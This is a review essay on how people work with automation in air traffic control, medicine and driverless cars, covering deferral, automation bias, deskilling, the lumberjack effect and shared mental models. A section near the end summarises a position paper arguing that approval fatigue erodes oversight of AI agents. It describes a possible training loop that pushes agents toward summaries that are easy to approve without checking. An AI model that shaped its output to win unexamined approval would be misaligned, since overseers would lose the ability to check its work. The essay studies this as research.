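| Triage, Boston | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
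| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.89–0.92 |

At discharge, where the clinicians were better than the model, hiding doubtful predictions prevented most or all of the damage the model would have done. At triage, where the model was better, hiding them removed useful advice. The combination beat both the clinician and the model in only one of the four rows, discharge at Vanderbilt, where it beat the clinician by less than 0.01.

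The clinicians' original decisions were real, but their responses to the model were simulated. Brown and colleagues assumed that a clinician would accept a prediction only if it indicated a worse outlook for the patient, and would then accept it always for certain high-risk patients and 20% of the time for others. Real clinicians might also infer something from a missing prediction. If they learn that the system shows only predictions that have passed a check, they may examine those less carefully, even though the auditor will still miss some errors.

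### Deciding how many people look

The best evidence for dividing work comes from the MASAI trial, which assigned mammograms by cancer risk without trying to work out who was likelier to be right. In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas on the images. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10.

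Earlier results on AI-supported mammography screening showed a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload and a 29% increase in cancers detected, as summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). It remained unclear whether less reading meant more missed cancers. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) answered this by counting interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

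The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the interval's upper limit, an 18% increase, narrowly meets that test. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, and the 12% cut in AusDoc's title is only the best estimate. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

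These figures imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while interval cancers fell only from about 93 to 82. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have appeared before the next screening. Finding them early may still have helped many of the women, but some might never have caused harm, and the trial's results so far cannot separate the two kinds of case.

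MASAI is only partly a test of deferral. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself, and the trial cannot separate the effect of routing from the effect of the AI's marks on the images. Its rule does avoid a problem that Shi and colleagues' routers failed to solve, because the AI had to estimate only which women were likely to have cancer, not which of its own answers were wrong. A second radiologist then read the cases where a miss was most likely to matter. A conflict-detection tool could similarly refer the pairs of aircraft with the highest estimated risk to a second controller, regardless of its confidence in its own answer.

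### Driverless cars and remote assistance

Driverless taxis go much further, because the car does all the driving and only occasionally asks a person a question. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo, the largest American operator, reported about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles. The agents do not watch or steer the cars. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), the company said that a car asks for advice in ambiguous situations, keeps driving itself while it waits, and can reject the answer. It also said that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent replies.

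Waymo's own safety comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries was 95% lower. Waymo's figures come from crash reports that it must file with the US road safety regulator, and other researchers can check them. The human figure comes from police records and is adjusted upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly three-quarters.

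The comparison is strong evidence that delegating nearly all of the driving to an automated system can be safer than human driving on city streets. It does not show how much the remote agents contribute, because it has no figures for cars operating without them. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the senator's office, found that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their agents help. The human benchmark also excludes freeways. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer said that the software and vehicles keep changing, so data from older miles may not describe the current system (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

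Asking a person can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that stopped correctly for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car prompted an agent in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the agent answered "No". The car could have rejected this advice, but it drove past the bus while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

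The freeway incidents of November 2026 may show the opposite weakness. On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November and that the company suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier pause. According to Sataua, the regulator found that cars kept entering construction zones despite Waymo's corrections.

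Remote assistance works only if the car detects that it needs help. A car that misclassifies a closed lane as open has nothing to trigger a request, just as a case can stay with a confident but mistaken model when the router should have sent it to a person. Neither news account reports whether the cars in November requested advice. Continuous monitoring might catch such errors, but it would again require people to keep watch for long periods, which they are bad at.

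### When a person should judge every case

Involving a person in every decision tends to help when she is at least about as accurate as the machine and makes different mistakes, as was true of the orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays. Shi and colleagues suggest keeping her judgement independent by asking for it before she sees the machine's answer, or by showing her the evidence without the machine's verdict, though they have not tested either method on their own tasks.

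Involving the operator usually lowers accuracy in the dominance trap, where the machine is clearly better and neither she nor the system can tell which of its answers are wrong. Giving her a vote, as in the admission study, does not avoid this. If her main role is to catch rare but serious errors, MASAI suggests she can do so more efficiently by concentrating on the cases with the most at stake.

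Dividing the cases is harder in air traffic control than in medicine, because the cases affect one another. One woman's mammogram has no effect on the next woman's, but if the computer turns flight AEU666 to resolve one conflict, it may create another with an aircraft that the controller is handling. The controller would have to follow the computer's traffic as well as her own to be able to take over a difficult pair at short notice. She would also get less practice on the routine conflicts that keep her skills up.

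## What happens to operators as automation does more of the work?

If a computer separates most of the aircraft in a sector, controllers are left to watch it and take over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that watching prepares them badly for taking over. They get less practice than when they handled every aircraft themselves, and because they have not been directing the traffic, they know less about where it is going. Yet they are most likely to have to take over in rare and difficult situations, such as a storm that closes half the sector, when they need more skill than usual.

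This argument combines several distinct problems. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a lecture for NASA, Wickens (2021) separates three: the operator may not notice that something is wrong, may not understand what is wrong, or may have lost the skill to fix it. Automation bias is a fourth, because an operator who is paying attention and still has her skills may follow bad advice from the system. The evidence for each problem comes from different settings, and some of it is much better than the rest.

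### Watching less

Partly automated cars provide the most direct evidence on monitoring. They control their own steering and speed, but the driver must supervise them constantly and be ready to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared this kind of driving with manual driving. With the automation on, drivers looked less at the road and more at other things, by about half a standard deviation (0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.73). The effect did not differ significantly between real roads and simulators, and a test showed no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results.

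Mental workload was almost the same in automated and manual driving, with a difference of 0.04 and an interval from -0.08 to 0.15, so having less to do may not explain why drivers look away. Vasta and Biondi suggest that bored drivers look for other things to occupy them, which is hard to reconcile with that result unless boredom sets in only after drivers get used to the system. One small on-road study offers a little support for this, since experienced users found automated driving less demanding than manual driving and inexperienced users did not.

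The evidence that drivers take up other tasks, such as using a phone, is weaker. The pooled increase was 0.28, but it came mostly from three simulator samples, which averaged 0.76. The seven on-road samples averaged 0.11, which was not statistically significant. This part of the literature did show signs of publication bias.

None of these figures measures crashes or how well drivers took over. American distraction guidelines address single glances longer than two seconds, and an average in standard deviations does not show how many glances were that long.

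### Losing track and following bad advice

An operator can watch the screen and still lose track of the traffic. Wickens describes research by Fitri Trapsilawati in Singapore, in which 48 people with air traffic control experience handled simulated traffic with an aid that proposed a solution to each conflict. The aid was always right for several blocks of traffic, then proposed a manoeuvre that would have caused a conflict with a third aircraft. While the aid was right, participants resolved more conflicts with it than without it, but their success rate fell sharply the first time it was wrong.

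Half of the participants also had a side view of the traffic, which showed the aircraft's altitudes graphically. They answered more questions about the traffic correctly, and the aid's first mistake harmed their performance much less. This is better evidence that poor awareness causes failures than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed what participants could see. However, the side view may have helped only by making the third aircraft easy to spot when participants checked the advice.

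The experiment cannot distinguish lost awareness from automation bias, because a participant who accepted the bad manoeuvre may have overlooked the third aircraft, or may have seen it and trusted the aid. The knee-scan study is more informative, because radiologists who gave up a right answer for the machine's wrong one had already read the scan correctly. Radiologists seldom made that switch, which suggests that automation bias is not the usual response to bad advice, at least in that setting.

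### Losing skill

The best-known recent evidence on how automation affects operators' skills comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) noted that working with AI might train clinicians or might erode their skills. Their study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how well doctors did without the tool once they were used to it. It compared unaided examinations at four Polish centres in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after.

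The Decoder reports that the study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the doctors' exposure to AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In an analysis that also included the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were about 31% lower after the exposure.

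That is a large drop in a measure that matters to patients. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that went without AI throughout, so other changes between the two periods, such as in workload or patient mix, may have contributed. It also involved only one AI system.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to waiting for the tool to mark adenomas, and searched less actively when it was off. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected over-reliance. A doctor might drop a habit of passive searching fairly quickly, but would need retraining to recover a lost skill. Testing the same doctors again after some weeks without the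 tool would help show which had happened.

There is also evidence against skill loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings "a reassuring signal". For now, it seems reasonable to treat skill loss in colonoscopy as a serious possibility that one observational study has raised but no study has confirmed or ruled out.

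### The lumberjack effect

Wickens and his colleagues predict that as the degree of automation rises, the operator and machine generally perform better while the automation works and worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder.

An experiment in Wickens's lecture shows the pattern. Participants moved a simulated robotic arm, of the kind astronauts train on, towards a target while avoiding a table and other hazardous areas. They steered by hand, followed an orange line that showed the path, or let an autopilot follow the line. They practised for several hours with automation that never failed, then completed six more trials in which it worked. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into the table, and the alarm meant to warn of nearby hazards also failed.

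The autopilot gave the best speed and accuracy when everything worked, but the worst results when the coordinates were wrong, because people often failed to stop it. The orange line alone improved on manual steering in normal trials and worsened performance very little when it was wrong.

Wickens expects the first automation failure to do the most damage, when the operator has no reason to expect one. Experiments with many failures may therefore underestimate the problem, because participants learn to watch for them.

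The main evidence for the effect is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues (2020) summarise and defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where "DOA" stands for degree of automation. Three of the four had helped write the meta-analysis. Each of the 18 experiments compared at least two versions of a system. The researchers ranked the versions by degree of automation, with manual work lowest and a version placed higher if it took on a later stage of the work, did more within a stage, or both.

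They then ranked the same versions by their results, treating two versions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 if the orders match, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows how many experiments went in each direction on the four main outcomes, and the average tau.

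| Outcome | Higher with more automation | No clear relation | Lower with more automation | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 1 | 3 | 5 | -0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 2 | 4 | 6 | -0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 2 | 4 | 5 | -0.29 |

The benefit in routine work is well supported, but the evidence for the costs comes from fewer experiments and is less consistent. The average for situation awareness was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.049). The analysis also counted following wrong advice as a sign of lost awareness, so this result partly measures automation bias. Because tau uses only rankings, it doesn't measure the size of an effect. A slight drop in performance after a breakdown counts as much as a disastrous one if both are statistically significant.

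The meta-analysis most emphasised the step from automation that analyses information to automation that also chooses an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this step, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and -0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six have a result for performance after a breakdown, so the second figure is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The proposed explanation is that people remember and understand a situation better when they have to produce the response themselves.

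If that step is as important as the meta-analysis suggests, it matters a good deal for air traffic control, where it separates the conflict warnings used today from the advisories still in simulators. But the meta-analysis did not find a safe middle level. Each step up in automation tended to add some risk, which counts against the common advice that a medium level is best.

### The dispute over professional operators

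Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) examined these four separately in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* and found little evidence of the lumberjack effect. For air traffic controllers, the degree of automation was unrelated to any of the outcomes. Airline pilots did better in routine work with more automation. The other two experiments used military personnel. More automation made no difference to routine performance in one and made it worse in the other.

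The evidence against the effect is also weak. Jamieson and Skraaning's table lists performance after a breakdown for only one of the four experiments, the one with controllers. The meta-analysis cites the pilots as an example of the trade-off but gives no figure for their performance when the automation was wrong.

Jamieson and Skraaning also had their own data from nuclear power plant simulators. They published the main experiment as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews in a full control room simulator used a computerised procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief system. Each crew used all four versions of the procedure system, which ranged from manual to highly automated. In some scenarios, a valve failed to close.

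As automation increased, the crews' situation awareness rose (p = 0.05), and the researchers found no effect on workload or on how the crews dealt with failures. The lumberjack effect predicts that more automation would reduce situation awareness and make the crews worse at handling the failed valve. The crews' own ratings did fit the prediction, because they felt more out of the loop as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) report this result and label it as support for the lumberjack model in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a presentation of this and three related studies.

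A related experiment at the French utility EDF found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. Most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and using the procedures was optional. In a third study, automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators supported it. Process experts reviewed 17 cases in which operators were probably out of the loop, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance did not occur.

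Wickens and colleagues made five objections to the 2020 paper.

- The valve that failed belonged to the plant. The procedure system, whose degree of automation the researchers varied, kept working.
- The measure of situation awareness asked which readings were important, when what counts in an emergency is knowing their current values.
- The paper gave too little weight to the crews' own reports of being out of the loop.
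- With eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real effect, and the paper did not report its statistical power.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure.

The objection about the valve is the most damaging. How a driver handles a burst tyre while her satellite navigation is working is little evidence of how she would cope if the navigation failed. A procedure system that keeps working might even help a crew to manage a broken valve. Jamieson and Skraaning seem to have been inconsistent about this. In 2018 they listed the experiment's null result for task performance under routine work and left the column for performance after a breakdown empty, but in 2020 they presented it as a result about failures.

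In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning replied to all five objections and stood by their conclusion that the lumberjack model lacks support in complex work. Their reply on situation awareness is better than some of the others. They point out in their presentation that the measure in question had responded to differences between scenarios and had worked well in an experiment on teamwork. This suggests that it measures something real, though not necessarily the awareness of current readings that Wickens and colleagues had in mind.

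The disagreement is partly about what a fair test would be. Wickens and colleagues want the automation itself to fail, either by giving wrong advice or by becoming unavailable. They also want performance measured before and after the failure, and operators' knowledge of the plant measured when it happens. Jamieson and Skraaning consider professional operators, realistic simulators and realistic tasks essential. An experiment could meet both sets of demands. The Singapore research comes fairly close, since it used people with air traffic control experience and an aid that failed without warning. But it did not include the failure of a less automated aid, so it could not show that performance drops more when a more automated aid fails.

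Such an experiment might not answer Jamieson and Skraaning's deeper objection. They doubt that "degree of automation" means much in a real plant, where dozens of automatic devices work at once. When they tried to check experts' rankings of six simulator scenarios against records of what the automation had done, they could justify almost any ranking by changing the formula. They also cite an American aviation report on airlines that defined fixed levels of cockpit automation and then abandoned them because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that do not form a single scale.

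People who have worked with reliable automation often respond poorly when it first fails, and in laboratory tasks the problem tends to grow when the automation also chooses the action. On balance, the evidence supports this narrower claim rather than the slogan that taller trees fall harder. Nobody has shown whether the laboratory pattern holds for experienced crews, so a designer of a nuclear control room would be unwise to take much comfort from the experiments so far.

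### Overseeing AI agents

Bainbridge's argument now also applies to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing these agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment.

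Mitchell and colleagues describe a user who has to get her own work done with an agent while checking that what it does is correct and safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than she can review them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. After enough requests, she stops reading them closely, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". She also takes shortcuts. In one study they cite, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The agent also does the work that would have kept her skills up, and a beginner in her place might never acquire them.

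Bainbridge's operator has too little to do until an emergency, whereas the agent's user makes decisions all day, most of them trivial. Both may miss the decision that matters. More frequent involvement would help the operator but might only tire the user.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that older automation did not have. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of good work, training will favour summaries that are even easier to approve without thought. They present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

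The paper also addresses three objections. The first is that people may adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to learn how they behave. The second objection is that better explanations would solve the problem. They reply that a tired user will not study explanations closely, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. The third is that better-aligned systems will need less oversight. They reply that training on human preferences cannot be relied on to produce such systems if the people giving approval are no longer checking properly.

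The argument is plausible, but its evidence of lasting harm is indirect. Some of it is programmers' own accounts of tedious supervision. A study found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but writing an essay differs from supervising an agent, and lower connectivity during a task does not show that anyone has lost an ability.

Behaviour at work is also hard to interpret. A user who approves an agent's requests faster every month may have stopped checking them, or the agent may have improved enough to deserve quicker approval. Planting known errors in the agent's work would help distinguish the two, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers do this to detect failing oversight. To find out whether the decline lasts, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and also test them without the agent.

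## What is a shared mental model, and does it improve safety?

An operator who has to catch a machine's mistakes needs to predict what it will do, and members of a human crew need to predict one another's actions. Many air traffic sectors have two controllers. The tactical controller talks to the pilots, while the planner arranges with neighbouring sectors how aircraft will enter and leave. If the tactical controller is busy separating AEU666 and BAW123, a good planner may see that she needs more room and, without being told, ask the next sector to delay a third aircraft.

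Expert teams often coordinate under pressure with very little talk. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993) proposed that they can do this because their members share a mental model, meaning that they understand the task, the equipment and one another similarly enough to expect the same things to happen next in a given situation. Each member can then prepare for what the others will do and pass on information before anyone asks for it.

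### What a team has to share

The 1993 theory distinguishes four mental models that each member may hold. The table applies them to the two controllers.

| Model | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The technical systems and how they work | The conflict-detection tool ignores storms |
| Task | Procedures, possible outcomes and how to handle them | How to get a climbing aircraft past one that crosses its path |
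| Team interaction | Roles, and who tells whom what and when | The planner checks with the tactical controller before accepting extra traffic |
| Teammates | Each person's skills, habits and preferences | The tactical controller likes to turn aircraft early |

Most later studies merge these into two models, one of the task and one of the team. A colleague's expert strategy, meaning how she usually chooses what to do and when, fits mostly in the last row.

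Team members don't need to know all the same things. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, give the example of a fighter aircraft with a pilot and a navigator. The pilot can leave the workings of the radar to the navigator, but she should know when the radar cannot supply crucial flight information so that she can provide it herself. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Secret of Building Successful Teams*, the psychologist Nancy Cooke says that a nurse, a surgeon and an anaesthetist would have no need for a team if they all had the same knowledge.

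Researchers therefore also study transactive memory, in which members know different things and know whom to ask. A crew probably needs both shared mental models and transactive memory. The word "shared" can wrongly suggest that more overlap is always better.

### Similar models and accurate models

A team can also share a model that is wrong. If both controllers wrongly believe that the conflict-detection tool accounts for storms, they will predict each other's actions correctly, but neither will check the tool's output in bad weather. They might be safer if only one of them believed it, because they could discover the disagreement. Researchers therefore distinguish similarity, how well members' models match each other, from accuracy, how well those models match the facts or an expert's model.

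Team members' mental models need only be similar when any convention will do. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews et al., 2022), a review of the theory and its application to AI, gives the example of which side to pass on in a corridor. Accuracy also matters when there is a right answer, as with the flight characteristics of an aircraft. The review cites Lim and Klein's (2006) field study of 71 military combat teams, in which the similarity and accuracy of members' mental models both predicted team performance.

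Accuracy is harder to score when experts disagree. If a controller's model is compared with only one expert's, a good approach might be scored as an error.

### How researchers measure sharing

A common method for measuring shared mental models uses relatedness ratings, in which each team member separately rates how closely connected each pair of concepts is, such as an aircraft's rate of climb and the time left before a conflict. Ten concepts make 45 pairs. A program turns each person's ratings into a network, and researchers calculate how much the networks overlap. This measures how people organise their knowledge, but two controllers with similar networks might still choose different turns.

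With concept maps, team members arrange prepared concepts or actions into a structure, often the order in which the team should carry them out. The maps show sequence well but show less about how members associate the concepts. Questionnaires, which are simpler still, show whether members agree on particular statements but not how they connect those statements.

In all three methods, the researcher usually chooses the content, so the results omit anything they didn't think to ask about. Asking a question can also change what the operator thinks. Andrews and colleagues point out that asking how trustworthy an AI system is may make the operator more sceptical of it.

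Prediction tests fit the theory most closely, because shared mental models are supposed to help by giving people compatible expectations. In such a test, a researcher could ask a pilot and copilot separately what air traffic control will tell them to do next. But a pilot who understands the procedures perfectly may answer wrongly because she missed a radio call, so the test partly measures situation awareness.

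The method used to measure sharing affects the results. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, pooled 23 studies to examine how closely sharing was related to team process, meaning activities such as planning, coordinating and backing one another up. The average correlation (on a scale from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation) was 0.27 in studies that used relatedness ratings, 0.17 with concept maps or card sorting, and -0.05 with questionnaires.

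The gap between ratings and maps could easily be due to chance, because those averages come from six and three studies, respectively. Results from the questionnaire studies varied so widely that their average means little. Sharing a mental model was positively related to team performance whatever the method, so the choice of method seems to matter more for explaining how teams work together than for predicting how well they perform.

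### Evidence from human teams

Some of the earliest evidence comes from bomber crews. In a 1952 study that Stout and colleagues describe, B-29 crew members took a multiple-choice test on their crewmates' duties. Those who scored higher belonged to crews with better performance ratings. This fits the theory, but capable people may do well both on tests and in aircraft.

Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, measured sharing directly. They had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a combat flight simulation on a personal computer. Each student separately rated how closely concepts about the task were related, and did the same for concepts about the team. Pairs whose models matched better, on either subject, went on to work together better and perform better. Once the researchers accounted for how well a pair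 worked together, matching models had no further detectable relation to performance. This fits the theory that shared models help by improving coordination.

*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010), the main meta-analysis, covers 65 studies and 3,738 teams. The table shows its average correlations with performance, which the researchers adjusted upward to allow for imprecise measurement. Objective measures include simulation scores and targets destroyed, while subjective measures are evaluations by supervisors or the teams themselves.

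| What the studies measured | All performance measures | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mental models, overall | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Similarity only | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy only | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Transactive memory | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| All team cognition | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

The correlation of 0.26 with objective performance is probably the most relevant to safety, because people who rate a team may give it credit for looking well coordinated. Differences in shared mental models account for about 7% of the variation in objective performance. The relation is modest, but perhaps useful if training can improve the models.

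DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that shared mental models correlated less strongly with performance in action teams, such as combat or operating-room teams (0.25), than in decision-making teams (0.40) or project teams (0.52). They had predicted, in line with the theory, that the correlation would be strongest in action teams, because their members must coordinate quickly. Most crews in safety-critical operations are closer to action teams than to the other two types.

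Later meta-analyses confirm the general relation but not all of the details. In *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) updated the data and found that shared knowledge was more strongly related to performance than transactive memory was, the reverse of the result in the table. In *Conditioning team cognition*, Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021) pooled 107 studies and found an overall correlation with performance of 0.35 for both kinds together, ranging from 0.22 to 0.42 depending on the type of team.

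Niler and colleagues argue that team cognition matters most when a team has little else to keep it working together. The relation was stronger in teams that depended heavily on outsiders and in teams without clear lines of authority. A cockpit crew with a captain in charge might therefore rely on team cognition less than the average team, while controllers, who constantly exchange traffic with neighbouring sectors, might rely on it more. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the relation did not differ meaningfully between new and well-established teams.

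Nearly all of this evidence concerns performance, and the 2010 meta-analysis has no separate category for accidents, injuries or near misses. Good performance often makes operations safer, but the two can conflict. For example, two controllers who understand each other very well could handle more traffic by leaving smaller safety margins, and they would score better on many performance tests.

The correlations also do not show that sharing a mental model causes good performance. Teams that work well together have more chance to talk and learn how their colleagues think, so good performance may instead lead to shared models. Shared mental models plausibly make operations safer, but these studies have not shown that they do.

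### Communication instead of matching knowledge

Cooke and her colleagues doubt that researchers should be looking for matching knowledge. In *Interactive team cognition* (2013), they argue that a team's thinking is an activity that takes place in its members' interactions. On this view, researchers should study the whole team in context, because comparing what each member knows misses most of the team's thinking. Cooke says that teams with "sketchy knowledge, but effective interactions, may succeed", while teams with ideal knowledge and poor interactions will not be effective.

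According to the 1993 theory, the planner delays the third aircraft because his model of the situation matches the tactical controller's. Cooke's theory would explain the delay by what passes between them, such as a question at the right moment or a change in how quickly she answers. It would predict that a pair who exchange such signals well can cope even if their understandings differ.

Training experiments give the interactive view some support. In *Knowledge training versus process training*, Gorman, Cooke and colleagues (2007) taught the members of some teams one another's roles, which should build shared knowledge. They made other teams follow a rigid coordination procedure, and disrupted the routine of a third set of teams so that they had to find new ways to coordinate. The teams trained with disruptions performed significantly better under high workload. Those trained with the rigid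 procedure did significantly worse in one of the later missions.

*Team coordination dynamics* (2010) reports that teams of mixed membership, without a long history of working together, adapted better to unexpected obstacles than long-standing teams. The long-standing teams should have done better if a shared history builds matching mental models and those models help teams adapt. But they may also have developed habits that were hard to change, which could have outweighed any benefit from understanding one another.

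Neither result rules out shared mental models. Training with disruptions could work partly by improving shared knowledge, because a team that has to improvise may learn a good deal about its members' roles. The 2010 meta-analysis also offers some evidence that interaction isn't all that matters. Team behaviour and cohesion together explained 11.6% of the variation in performance, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%. Interaction could still account for the increase if the measures of behaviour were too crude to capture how the teams interacted.

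An experiment could separate the theories by varying both kinds of training independently, measuring how closely team members' mental models match, recording their communication, and preventing some teams from talking during an emergency. If performance depends mainly on matching knowledge, the teams with the best-matched models should cope best when they cannot talk. If it depends mainly on interaction, teams trained with disruptions should do better than other teams when they can talk, even if their models match no better, and should lose much of that advantage when they cannot.

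Both may well be true, depending on how much time a crew has. Its members can clear up a misunderstanding by talking if they have ten minutes, but they have to rely on what they already know if they must act within ten seconds.

### When one member is a machine

Sharing a mental model with a machine could mean that the operator understands the machine, that the machine contains a usable model of the operator, or that both work from a common record of goals and the current state. None of these requires the machine to think like a person. As a practical test, Andrews and colleagues suggest asking whether the person and the machine have compatible expectations about the task and each other.

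Much of a machine's behaviour is also fixed. If a conflict-detection tool does not account for storms, the controller cannot reach a common understanding with it, as she could with a new colleague. The accuracy of her model of the tool therefore matters more than mutual agreement.

#### The operator's model of the machine

Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied this in two papers from 2019, before the current generation of AI systems. In *Beyond Accuracy*, people repeatedly decided whether to accept an AI system's recommendation, and had to learn from experience when it was likely to be wrong. The pattern of errors mattered as well as their number. People learned the pattern more easily if a simple rule described when the system failed, if it failed consistently under that rule, and if the task had few features to track. An operator may therefore do better with a tool that always fails in storms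 than with a slightly more accurate one whose errors seem random.

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, the same group showed that an update can make an AI system more accurate but make the person and system together perform worse. Suppose a tool judges 100 pairs of aircraft and is wrong only on the 20 that involve storms. The controller has learned this, so she checks and corrects those 20, and together they get all 100 right. An update fixes the storm cases but introduces ten errors in clear weather. The tool's score rises from 80 to 90, but the controller still checks only the storm cases and misses the new errors, so their combined score falls from 100 to 90.

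Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In this example, it is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. On three high-stakes prediction tasks, they found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. They could improve compatibility by penalising new errors during training, although this could reduce accuracy somewhat.

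A designer might reasonably accept the less compatible update and retrain the controllers, particularly if the update is much more accurate. But someone has to tell the controllers what has changed, or they will find out only when the new errors occur.

#### The machine's model of the operator

Most task-specific tools contain no representation of their user. Andrews and colleagues reviewed the field in 2022 and found no version of a shared human-AI mental model that had been quantitatively linked to better team performance. They also found no study that had measured the mental models of both the human and AI members of a team. Some researchers said a robot had a shared model without checking what its human partner knew, and another study relied on people's own ratings of how well they and a virtual character understood each other.

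*Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making* (Walsh, 2023) tested the idea more directly by having participants make decisions using maps, with advice from an AI system. Walsh varied whether participants had information about how the AI worked and whether the AI had a model of how they made decisions. Performance improved when each had a model of the other, but the effects were mixed when only one did. When the AI had a model of the participants, they opened fewer sources of information, which Walsh treated as a sign of less effort.

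Less effort may simply mean less checking. One of the five groups also worked with models that contained errors, so comparisons with that group may partly reflect the harm from wrong information. The experiment is encouraging evidence that a machine's model of its user can help, but choosing from maps is very different from running a busy sector, and Walsh did not measure safety.

#### A common record

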